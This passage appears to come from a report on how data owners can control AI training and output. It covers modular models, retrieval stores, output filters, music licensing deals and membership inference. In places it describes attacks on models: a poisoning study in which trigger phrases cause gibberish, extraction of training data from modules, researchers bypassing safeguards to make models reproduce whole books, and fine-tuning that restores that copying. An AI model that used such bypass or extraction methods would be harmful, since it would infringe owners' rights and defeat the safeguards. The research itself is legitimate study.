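The law can also protect a barrier after technology has defeated it. If removing the noise were unlawful, the image company would have no right to use a removal method invented in 2030. But US circumvention law prohibits defeating access controls, and the archive's noise is more like a control on use, since everybody can still see the pictures. An owner with a keyed scheme has a better case, because only people with the key receive the clean version. The EU's broader rule, which also covers copy controls, may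 protect both. Even under that rule, the archive would have to show that the noise restricts copying, although anyone can save the file and the noise impairs only later training.

Enforcement would be hard in any case, because a developer cleans pictures on its own machines, where the archive cannot see. The developer may also compress or resize every picture for ordinary reasons without knowing that this weakens the noise. Removing a watermark that names the owner might be easier to challenge, because American law also prohibits removing copyright information to conceal infringement. The archive would still need to prove what the developer knew and intended.

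Noise also affects people who are legally allowed to train models on the data. In the EU, the archive would probably have to give the key or clean copies to research organisations, which can mine its pictures despite an opt-out. In the United States, noise may prevent a use years before a court decides that the use is fair. A licence can make exceptions for such users, but everyone receives the same altered file.

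### Text

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images, mostly small ones in labelled classes. Li and colleagues describe text, audio and sensor data as underexplored, and *Learnability Lock* left formats other than images to future work. Text is difficult mainly because it has no equivalent of a faint change. A colour value can move from 120 to 124 unnoticed, but replacing a word usually changes the sentence's meaning.

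Xinzhe Li, Ming Liu and Shang Gao adapted Huang and colleagues' method to text in 2023. Their full version required knowledge of the model and could change the meaning of a passage. They also found simpler patterns that an author could insert without that knowledge, and these worked for tasks such as classifying texts and answering questions. In those tasks each training example has a correct answer, so a model can learn to associate a false cue with that answer.

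A language model mostly learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text, so there is no separate label for a cue to predict. An owner would have to make every next word easy to predict from the cue rather than from the surrounding words, while leaving the article readable. Hidden characters could carry the cue, but developers routinely strip them out when they prepare text. A developer could also have another model rewrite the article, which would keep the facts and remove the cue.

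A few doctored documents can affect a large language model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the input, though the models otherwise behaved normally. An owner could use such documents to sabotage a developer, at some legal risk, but they would not prevent the model from learning what the owner's other documents say. Even if noise protected the archive's photographs perfectly, the image company could still train a language model on the annotations that the archive's staff wrote to describe them.

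## Can permission be checked each time a model runs?

An owner who alters data before release can choose the protection only once. A check at inference happens every time somebody uses the model, so whoever runs it can later refuse a user they previously accepted. Companies that keep a model on their own servers already do this with logins and payments, but their check covers the whole model. The archive would want a narrower check that lets every customer use the model but gives only those with a licence access to what it learned from the archive's collection.

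### Why an ordinary model has no such switch

Every dataset adjusts the same weights, so no single weight holds only the archive's contribution, and the developer can't turn that contribution off. Training one model with the data and one without it would work for a single owner, but ten owners who can each say yes or no would require 1,024 models. Machine unlearning tries to remove a dataset's influence after training, but it changes the model for every user at once.

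Standard mixture-of-experts models seem hard to divide by subject. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that these experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than subjects like law or medicine, so a single document draws on most of them. In its tests, keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores in that subject by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by 15.

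Their own model lost only 1 and 3 points in the same tests, because during training all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. But the groups form around subjects, so two newspapers covering the same subjects would probably end up in the same group. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) looked for separable groups in Command A+, a large commercial model. Of six families of languages and skills, only Arabic passed the stricter test, and Spanish and maths passed a looser one. A developer who wants one expert per owner therefore has to arrange it before training starts.

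### How FlexOlmo separates each owner's data

The most complete attempt so far comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a language model in which each owner trains an expert module without handing over any data. If the archive contributed its annotations, the process would go like this:

1. Ai2 trains a public model on web text and gives every owner a copy. This model has 7 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens.
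2. The archive duplicates the expert network in each layer of the public model. One copy remains the public module, and the other will become the archive's module.
3. The archive trains on its own computers. Only its module and the part of the router that points to it can change. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen.
4. The archive sends Ai2 the finished module and its part of the router, and keeps the annotations.
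5. Ai2 places all the owners' modules side by side and combines their parts of the router into one table.

Each owner's module learns to work with the same frozen public model, so the modules are compatible even though their owners never exchanged anything. In a smaller experiment with three restricted datasets, the combined model scored 46.7 on average with this training method and 38.8 without it.

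The router works by multiplication. In each layer, the model represents the current token as a list of numbers, x, and the router table W has one row for each module. The calculation is:

scores: r = W x

output: y = Σ softmax(r)ᵢ × Mᵢ(x), added up over the k modules with the highest scores

Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Before training, the archive's row is the average of numerical descriptions of a thousand of its documents, so a token from a similar document gets a high score for the archive's module. During training, each owner's module is scored only against the public one. Shi and colleagues therefore also lower the score of every owner's module slightly, so that the router falls back on the public module unless an owner's module is clearly the better match.

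Suppose the model uses all three of its modules, one each from the public data, a newspaper and the archive. To keep the arithmetic short, x is (1, 2) and each module outputs one number.

| Module | Router row | Score | Output | Share with all on | Share with archive off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0, 1) | 2 | 10 | 24.5% | 73.1% |
| Newspaper | (1, 0) | 1 | 20 | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| Archive | (1, 1) | 3 | 40 | 66.5% | – |

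With all three modules on, the layer's output is 0.245 × 10 + 0.090 × 20 + 0.665 × 40, or about 30.9. The operator switches the archive off by deleting its row. The other scores stay at 2 and 1, their shares grow to total 1, and the output becomes about 12.7. Nothing in the archive's module can affect this second output. In the real model, x has 4,096 numbers, and the router repeats the calculation for every token in each of 32 layers.

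A server could apply this to licences by looking up the customer's account and leaving out the rows the customer has no right to use. The same model could serve a museum with the archive's module on and an advertising agency with it off. Shi and colleagues have such cases in mind, including licences that forbid commercial use and companies that let engineers see only some of their code.

They say that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its data. This holds only for data that the public model was not trained on. The archive's annotations are already on its website, and if Ai2's web text included that website, the public module would keep what it learned from them. An optional last step also weakens the guarantee a little. To improve the router, each owner can pick public documents that resemble its private ones, and Ai2 then adjusts all the rows together on those documents. After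 an owner leaves, the remaining rows would still reflect its choice of documents.

### How well it worked, and what opting out costs

Shi and colleagues trained modules on seven datasets that stood in for restricted data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They assembled all seven themselves, so no real data owners took part. The full model had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time because the router picked four of the eight modules for each token.

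In the reported results, FlexOlmo improved on the public model by an average of 41 per cent across 31 tasks. The average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, which is about 24 per cent, so the larger figure must come from another way of averaging. Most of the gain came from subjects in which the public model was very weak. The maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the coding score from 1.1 to 17.2, while the score on a set of general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of merging separately trained models by 10.1 per cent.

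Keeping the datasets apart modestly lowered scores in the smaller experiment, where FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5. The ordinary model needed about twice as much computing to train, though, and averaged only 46.3 when trained with the same amount as FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo needs more computing to run, however. A version with three active modules used 2.5 times as much computing per answer as a standard model with 7 billion weights.

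Shi and colleagues removed the news module to measure the effect of opting out. The model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The loss could be much larger for maths, where the public model knows very little and the other modules would probably not make up the difference. An owner could use such a test in negotiations to show roughly how much the model gains from their data. The test might also show that the model gains almost nothing, which seems likely for the archive because its 200,000 short annotations would come to a few million tokens, while each of the seven datasets contained between 10 and 202 billion.

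### What a module can leak

The archive keeps its files under this arrangement but gives away weights trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested whether the data could be extracted from the weights. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and had it continue each one ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

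The attack "extracted" 0.1 per cent of the documents from the public model, which had not been trained on the maths data, presumably because some of them continue in an obvious way. It extracted 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with the maths module, and 60 per cent from a model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, so the attack does work when a model has memorised its training data. Ai2's public announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), cites the 0.7 per cent figure to reassure owners. But the rate was 1.6 per cent for the maths module on its own, and anyone who receives a module can run it separately. At that rate, an attacker would extract about 3,200 of the archive's 200,000 annotations.

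An attacker also needs the opening of each document, which makes the attack harder against truly private files. But better attacks may appear after the archive has handed over its module. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the module much. This puts a mathematical limit on leakage but usually makes the module less accurate. Each owner can decide separately whether to use differential privacy.

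### Smaller modules and better routing

A full FlexOlmo module is as large as the public module, which is wasteful for a small collection. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) stores only a compressed correction to the public module. Instead of a full table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which contains a million numbers, a correction of rank 8 stores two tables of 1,000 by 8, or 16,000 numbers in total. The model adds their product to the public weights.

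Pirchert and colleagues compressed six of Ai2's published modules this way and tested the results on 120 tasks. The best mixture averaged 47.18, compared with 45.46 for the full-sized modules, and had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion. The maths module became worse when compressed. Knowledge tasks needed much smaller corrections than reasoning tasks, which is encouraging for an archive, whose data is mostly facts about pictures. But these modules had already learned from billions of tokens before they were compressed, and an archive would need to train a small one from little data.

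*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) focuses on the router, which has to direct private material to the right module without being trained on any. FlexOlmo's optional step uses the public documents that most resemble the owner's data, but these are often near-copies of one another. MetaMoE scores a set of public documents for variety as well as resemblance. Owners also train their modules partly on these documents, so the modules and the router share some training material. MetaMoE outperformed other recent methods, including on image tasks.

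Two features of MetaMoE would worry a licensor. The owner tells the central server which public documents it picked, and it picks them by comparing them with its private data. A hospital whose list was full of articles on one rare disease would therefore reveal something about its patients, although Jiang, Chen and Pan maintain that the list carries no private information because the documents are public. MetaMoE also finishes by adjusting all the modules together on the public documents the owners picked. Deleting the archive's module afterward leaves other modules that trained on documents chosen to resemble the archive's data.

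### One developer, several modules

FlexOlmo suits owners who will not hand over their data. If a developer already holds all the data under licence, it can build the modules itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to give dangerous knowledge, such as virology, only to trusted users. GRAM adds small modules to an ordinary language model and uses the label on each batch of data to decide which weights may change. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, but the shared weights change only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

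A single training run then produces a model for every combination of modules. In a test with four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), switching modules off worked about as well as training a separate model without the data, and producing five versions took a fifth of the training computation. This was true for models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well the modules stay separate after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

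GRAM's advantage for licensing is that it tolerates missing labels, which are very common in real datasets. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and tested how well the model still performed on the switched-off subjects. GRAM matched a standard model 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained without the labelled data on those subjects but with the unlabelled data left in. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

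Part of that 60 per cent comes from general skill with language, which helps on any subject, but part probably comes from restricted data that reached the shared weights. FlexOlmo's frozen public module would better suit an owner who wants no trace of its data in the model after a licence ends.

It may also be possible to add modules to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts in models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In one experiment on Intern-S2, removing the new experts cut the score on a test of hazardous biology by 15.1 points and the general-knowledge score by only 1.0. The biology score was still 64.3 per cent, which means much of the knowledge remained outside the experts.

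### Keeping the text outside the weights

An older design avoids training on restricted text altogether. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained the weights only on text that was in the public domain or under permissive licences, and put everything else in a searchable store. For every token it writes, the model looks in the store for passages that resemble the text so far and checks which word came next in each. It then combines the two sources:

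P(next word) = λ × P(from the weights) + (1 − λ) × P(from the store)

Suppose the model is completing a sentence about Whitby. Its weights give "harbour" a probability of 10 per cent, and the archive's annotations in the store give it 70 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the combined probability is 40 per cent. If the archive withdraws, the operator deletes its annotations from the store, so the model can no longer retrieve them. The archive can withdraw a single annotation just as easily, which no module allows. The operator can also see which passages influenced an answer and could pay their owners accordingly.

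Min and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that were rare in the model's training data, it averaged 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a similar model trained mostly on restricted text, averaged 11.3, so the store closed about 90 per cent of the gap. With the store, the model beat Pythia on news and hospital notes, but on books the store closed only 28 per cent of the gap. The test favoured SILO, because each store held the same kind of text as the test and the models were small, with 1.3 billion weights.

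The store contains the text itself, so whoever runs it has a copy and may need permission for that copy. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not entirely remove the legal risk, although they think crediting sources and letting owners opt out would strengthen a fair use defence. Under terms like the RSL standard's, an owner could refuse training and still license this use, because the text serves as input to the model.

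### Training a model to refuse

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave all the data in shared weights and teach the model to recognise where its answers come from. They gave each of five training datasets a tag. During training, a special marker and a tag sometimes preceded a question. If the tag matched the question's dataset, the correct response was a refusal. Otherwise, it was the normal answer. A developer can later block one dataset by putting a tag in front of a user's question, without changing the model.

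In tests on two models with 8 billion weights each, the models refused nearly all questions related to the blocked dataset and almost none of the others. They also correctly identified the dataset behind an answer about 96 per cent of the time. But the datasets differed greatly in subject, and included medical conversations and questions about invented authors. Two photo archives with similar collections would be much harder to tell apart.

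A tag leaves the knowledge in the weights unchanged. If the operator forgets the tag, or an attacker phrases a question in a way that the model does not associate with the dataset, the model answers normally. DebugLM is therefore useful to a developer who wants to stop using a disputed dataset the same day, but it is a poor basis for a licence. FlexOlmo can instead be set up to keep a module off unless the server finds a valid licence.

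### Data that only one model can read

All these designs control what a model learned. An owner may also want to control which model can process a file, for example when a hospital sends scans to one approved diagnostic service. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces non-transferable examples for this purpose. The method adds strong noise to a picture that interferes with other models but not the approved one.

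Most image models begin by multiplying the picture by a table of weights. The output of this first layer changes a lot when the picture changes in some directions and hardly at all when it changes in others. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, lists these directions and the factor by which the layer multiplies each one. The insensitive subspace consists of all combinations of the directions whose factor is below a small threshold. The owner generates random noise within that subspace and adds it to the picture. Another model has different weights and therefore a different insensitive subspace, so the same noise disrupts it.

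For example, suppose a picture consists of two numbers, (1, 2), and the approved model's first layer is (0, 1). The layer's output is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. If the owner adds (5, 0), the picture becomes (6, 2), and the output is still 2. But for another model whose first layer is (0.6, 0.8), the same change raises the output from 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 to 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2.

Wang, Ma and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability. The first is an upper limit on how far the noise shifts the approved model's first-layer output, and it shrinks as the threshold is lowered. The second is a lower limit on how much further the noise shifts another model's output than the approved model's, and it grows with the strength of the noise and the difference between the two models' sensitive directions. In the example, the approved model's output shifts by 0 and the other model's by 3. The bounds extend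 to a model's final answer only under further assumptions about the later layers, so the experiments matter more than the proofs.

When ResNet-50 was the approved model on ImageNet, it classified 80.2 per cent of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent of the originals. Four other models got about 0.1 per cent right, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. The gap was smaller when SwinV2 was the approved model. Its own accuracy fell from 80.9 to 71.7 per cent, while another model still reached 12.9 per cent. Models with the same design as the approved one but different weights also failed on the altered pictures, as did models briefly retrained on altered pictures with correct labels.

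The method takes about a tenth of a millisecond per picture. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, gives a much stronger guarantee but took more than 30 minutes per picture in the same researchers' setup.

Non-transferable examples have considerable limits. They protect only data that somebody feeds to a finished model, and do nothing about a model that has already trained on the originals. The owner needs access to at least the first layer of the approved model's weights, which a company may not want to share. If the model's weights are public, anybody can run it. The altered pictures look like random noise to people, so the archive could not put them on its website. Because the method approves only a model, the service that runs it still has to decide which customers may use it.

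### Who controls the switch?

A switch inside a model protects the owner only while someone trustworthy controls it. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between zero and one, then fully restored the missing capability just by raising the number back to one. Similarly, anyone with the weights of FlexOlmo and all its modules can restore a deleted router row.

Ai2 tells owners that they can deactivate their data at any time, but that is true only on machines whose operators respect the request. Ai2 has published most of FlexOlmo's modules, and Pirchert and colleagues legitimately used six of them to build their compressed versions. Their work shows that anyone with a module can shrink, merge or run it without asking whoever supplied the data.

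*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that a trustworthy operator would have to run. A monitor collects information about each request, such as the user's role. An allocator decides how much of the model the request may use, and an enforcer applies that decision inside the model. The paper's own enforcer splits each table of weights into ordered parts and uses only the first few for a restricted user. The complete weights stay on the machine, and the highest setting restores the whole model, so all three components are only as reliable as the company that runs them.

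The developer's own server is the obvious place to check permission. Customers send it questions and never receive the weights, so they cannot restore a module. The archive has to rely on the developer to run the check, much as it relied on the university, but it has a contract with the developer and could ask for records of when its module was on.

The archive could instead run the module itself, but FlexOlmo would have to contact it up to 32 times for every token. At 20 milliseconds per exchange, a 300-token answer could take more than three minutes. A searchable store is easier for the archive to host, because the model can fetch a passage once and read it alongside the question. When Min and colleagues tried this simpler retrieval, it closed only 27 per cent of the gap with Pythia, compared with about 90 per cent for the word-by-word method. The operator would also receive a copy of every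 passage the model fetched.

With confidential computing, the check can run on somebody else's machine. This works like training on a protected machine, except that the archive encrypts its module instead of its photographs and the agreed software includes the licence check. The hardware has the same weakness, so the archive should not rely on a machine in the customer's own building.

For open-weight models, the only dependable way to disable a module is to leave it out of the download. Roland and colleagues suggest this for dangerous capabilities. It would also suit the university in the archive's case, which could publish a model without the archive's module and keep the module on its own server for approved researchers. The downstream firm would then receive nothing that the module had learned. The university could still leak the module or quietly turn it on for a paying customer. The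 archive could test for this by opening an account without a licence and asking about details that appear only in its annotations. A correct answer would be suspicious, but the model might also have learned it from a copy of the annotations in the public training data.

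## How are licences enforced on what a deployed model produces?

A permission check determines who may use a model or one of its modules. Many licences signed since late 2025 also regulate the model's answers by specifying which requests a service must refuse, how much its output may copy and whether customers can take the results elsewhere. These terms suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, because every answer passes through software the company controls.

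### Checking one request

Suppose the archive licenses its photographs and annotations to a company that runs a public AI service. The licence allows training but forbids the service to reproduce individual items. The company could enforce that as follows:

1. Before the model sees a request, a filter compares it with a list of protected names and titles. A small classifier looks for misspellings and obvious descriptions. The service refuses a request to copy a named photograph.
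2. The model produces a draft answer.
3. The service calculates fingerprints from the draft, which are short codes that depend on its content, and looks them up in a database of fingerprints from protected works.
4. If enough codes match, the service blocks the draft, has the model try again, or cuts the copied part down to a short quotation with a link.
5. The service logs the result and any licensed works it used, so that it can report to the archive and divide payments.

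The song generator Suno already blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Such a filter works best on names, so someone who describes a singer's voice, decade and favourite subjects without naming anyone may still get a song that resembles the singer's work.

Text filters usually look for runs of identical words. For example, the annotation "Three women mend nets on the west pier at Whitby while a boy watches" has 14 words and therefore ten overlapping runs of five. If the model writes "the old west pier" instead, six of the ten runs survive and the filter can still catch the copy. But if the model writes "At Whitby's west pier, a boy looks on as three women repair their nets", no run of five survives, although every fact is the same. Looking for shorter runs would catch more copies,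 but it would also block sentences that were not copied, since many people have written "west pier at Whitby".

Audio fingerprints, which phone apps use to identify songs, record pairs of prominent notes and the time between them. Two recordings match if many of these pairs line up. The method works well despite background noise and compression, but it can miss a new performance because the timing changes, even if that performance infringes the copyright in the tune. Software that compares melodies can help but produces more false alarms.

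Copy detectors can't catch imitation of style, because a new song in a singer's style may not repeat a single bar of the singer's earlier songs. Copyright also does little to prevent such imitation, so an owner who wants to control it has to set limits in the contract.

### How much text gets past the safeguards

In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang published a test of whether four commercial language models would reproduce whole books while the companies' safeguards were running. They measured the share of each book that a model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, after which Claude reproduced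 95.8 per cent of the book and GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent.

The settings differed for each model, so these figures are not a fair ranking. The companies have since replaced all four models. The figures also measure what a determined tester can get, far more than an ordinary customer would see. Still, two widely used services had no working barrier against copying one of the world's most famous books.

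Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in the training data, so they are less likely to reproduce obscure works word for word. They would probably rarely reproduce the archive's annotations this way. A greater risk to the archive is a service that answers questions about old Whitby well enough that nobody needs the archive, and a copy filter would not prevent that.

### Walled gardens and download limits

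The two big music settlements of late 2025 differed on whether customers could keep the songs they made. Universal Music Group, the largest record company, settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October. Universal Music Group (2025) announced a subscription service for 2026 with a model trained only on licensed music. Until then, Udio would keep its existing service running inside a "walled garden", with fingerprinting and filtering. Udio promptly switched off downloads of audio, video and stems (the separate tracks for voice and instruments). Its notice to customers, *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership*, also lists 1,000 extra song-making credits for each subscriber.

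Udio will encrypt the streams in its licensed app, Starstruck, put an inaudible watermark in every song and keep a database of fingerprints of everything its customers make, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Distributors and streaming services will be able to compare new uploads with the database and block any that came from Udio. By July 2026 Udio had hired BuyDRM to encrypt its existing streams so that only approved players can open them, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

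Udio needs the other two layers because encryption cannot stop somebody from recording a song as it plays. Those layers depend on companies that never signed the Universal deal. A distributor can enforce such a rule if it wants to. In April 2026, Believe, which supplies music to streaming services, blocked songs made with Suno, but by September it had become Suno's partner.

Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025 and allowed users to download the songs they generate. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2025), told users that downloading would require a paid account and that each paid tier would have a monthly limit. The limits took effect on 3 September 2026, and Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets them at 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier. Free users, despite the original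 plan, get seven downloads in total, for personal use only, and any user can buy more.

Pro subscribers previously had no download limit. Their monthly allowance was 2,500 credits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, and that was enough for about 500 songs. They can now download about one song in 25. Suno says the aim is to make mass export harder for "bad actors". But Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, its production software, and under Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song and all its stems count as a single download. Somebody who wants to flood streaming services may therefore only need the more expensive subscription.

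The Warner agreement also required Suno to retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready, which Suno did when it launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026. This is the strongest term in either settlement, and Suno could carry it out in a day because nobody else had the weights. *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) quotes Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, as saying that the company trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony. Axios reported, however, that v6 drew on preferences learned from earlier models. Suno generates two versions of each song and learns from which one the user prefers.

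Outsiders can check little of this. Suno did not disclose which catalogues it used or how much of them (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). It also runs its own filters and counts its own downloads. The companies have not published the financial terms or any penalty for breach, so Warner's remedy is presumably to end the licence or go back to court.

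Universal has not settled with Suno, and a key reason was its insistence on a walled garden, which keeps songs on the platform where they were made, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. Streaming services typically pay artists from a shared pool, so each play of an exported AI song slightly reduces what everyone else receives. Suno argues that people who make a song want to own it, and it had more than two million paying subscribers. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in September 2026. That month Universal signed a licence with the audio company ElevenLabs for a platform where fans remix songs by artists who agree to take part. ElevenLabs (2026) described the platform as still in development.

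### The agreement over lyrics in Claude

A court case can also produce rules for outputs before the parties agree on a licence. In October 2023 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics and reproducing them. They asked the court for an immediate order against both. The parties settled the part of that request about reproduction with an agreement that the court approved in January 2025.

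Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to new models, though it may change them as long as they stay about as effective. The publishers check Claude's output, and if they find that it still reproduces their lyrics, they notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain how and when it will fix the problem or state that it will not. The judge can settle any remaining dispute.

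The publishers have the same access as any customer, so they can test Claude with their own questions but cannot see how often other people receive lyrics. The agreement lasts only as long as the lawsuit and does not restrict training. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. The agreement does not protect other publishers. Reservoir sued Anthropic and Suno on the same day in October 2026, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026).

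### Licensing characters for video

A licence can also permit outputs that a service would otherwise have to refuse. In December 2025 Disney agreed to a three-year licence that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices. A filter for such a licence has to allow a masked superhero but refuse the actor who plays him, so a list of forbidden names is not enough. OpenAI was to run those controls itself.

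The arrangement did not last long enough to show how well this worked. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal ended too. An owner paid through a licensed product, rather than by a fee for training, bears the risk that the developer will discontinue the product.

### Paying for each use

News publishers have mostly sold flat-fee licences. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. Under such a deal, nobody has to track how often an article is used, but the publisher earns no more if its work turns out to be unusually useful.

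Other deals base payment on use. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that passes 80 per cent of the revenue to publishers. A publisher earns money when subscribers visit its pages, when Perplexity's answers cite them and when an AI agent uses them to complete a task, all of which Perplexity itself counts.

Under any scheme like this, the log determines the payment. If a service sets aside $10,000 a month for its sources, and 1,000 of its 500,000 source uses that month are of the archive's annotations, the archive receives $20. The service can calculate this because it fetches the annotations while answering and can record each use. A model that answers from its weights fetches nothing, so the service has no uses to count.

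Some companies instead estimate how much each source contributed to an output. ProRata, an AI search company that Universal counts among its partners, does this for each answer and shares half its revenue on that basis. Stim, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, introduced an AI licence in September 2025 that requires developers to use an outside company's software to trace generated songs back to the works they learned from, so the developer that owes the royalties doesn't do the measuring. Resemblance between a generated song and an existing one is weak evidence that the existing song influenced it, because a slow love song resembles thousands of others. A rough estimate may still be good enough for dividing a royalty pool if everyone accepts the method in advance.

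If only the provider has records of a model's outputs, an owner may need a court order to see them. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that its users' conversations were private, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stricter checks on outputs usually require keeping more records of what customers ask. Before signing a licence, a licensor would do better to negotiate a right to audit a sample of the records.

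### The EU code's duties on outputs

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies even to developers that have signed no licence. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop their models from reproducing training content "in an infringing manner", and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Both duties apply whether the developer runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. For an open-source model, the developer must instead warn against infringing uses in the documentation, rather than forbid them in the terms.

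Signatories must also name a contact person and accept complaints from rightsholders. A rightsholder who finds its work in a model's output can therefore complain without a contract, but the code doesn't limit how many words may match or set an error rate that a filter must meet. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still requires it to have a copyright policy. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act.

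### What output controls leave untouched

Output controls address the copying that customers see and that competes most directly with the original. A company can add a new song to its database and block copies of it the same day, without retraining the model. An owner who finds copied output can document it with a screenshot, which is much easier than proving what happened during training.

But filters also help the developer defend unlicensed training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between Claude and its users so that no infringing copy reached them, and the plaintiffs did not claim that any had. That made it easier to find the training fair. An owner who wants to be paid for training may therefore gain little from a better filter, and may even lose some bargaining power. In Europe, a filter may not be a complete defence, because the Munich court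 that ruled on song lyrics found that the model itself contained a copy of them.

Like permission checks, these controls need a company willing to run them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI at inference, focusing on safety regulation rather than copyright. Fifteen use technology that large providers already run commercially, but Ansari found them ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, though those on the surrounding platform can survive.

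Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model start copying again. In 2026 Xinyue Liu, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models, including GPT-4o, for a writing task that a company might want, and the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. The fine-tuning material did not include those books, so the text must have been in the original weights, where the companies' refusals had hidden it without removing it.

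The archive's ability to enforce its licence depends largely on who runs the model. The AI service in the example above can filter and log outputs, and its contract requires it to. The image company that scraped the website owes the archive no such duty, although it may install a filter to avoid lawsuits or comply with the EU code. The downstream firm runs the university's open-weight model on its own computers, where it can delete any filter that came with the download and nobody counts the model's outputs. The archive could still ask picture agencies and online marketplaces to check uploads against fingerprints of its photographs, as Udio wants music distributors to do. That would catch near-copies offered for sale there, but it would miss new pictures in the same style and anything the firm used privately.

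## How can an owner prove that a model was trained on its data?

An owner who sues over a data licence has to show that the developer used the data. Developers usually keep their training sources private, and a model's weights contain no list of them, so the licence is hard to enforce without other evidence of what the model was trained on.

*SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to audit datasets for copyright, divides the methods by whether the owner has to change the data. Non-intrusive methods don't change the data and look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. They are the only option for data that is already in circulation, such as the photographs on the archive's website. Intrusive methods place a mark in the data before release and look for the mark later. Unlike unlearnable noise, a mark does not stop anyone from training a good model.

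### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the datasets contained hospital discharge records, where even the presence of someone's record is private.

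A model tends to have a lower penalty L on items it has trained on. The simplest test sets a threshold τ and flags an item x if

L(x) < τ

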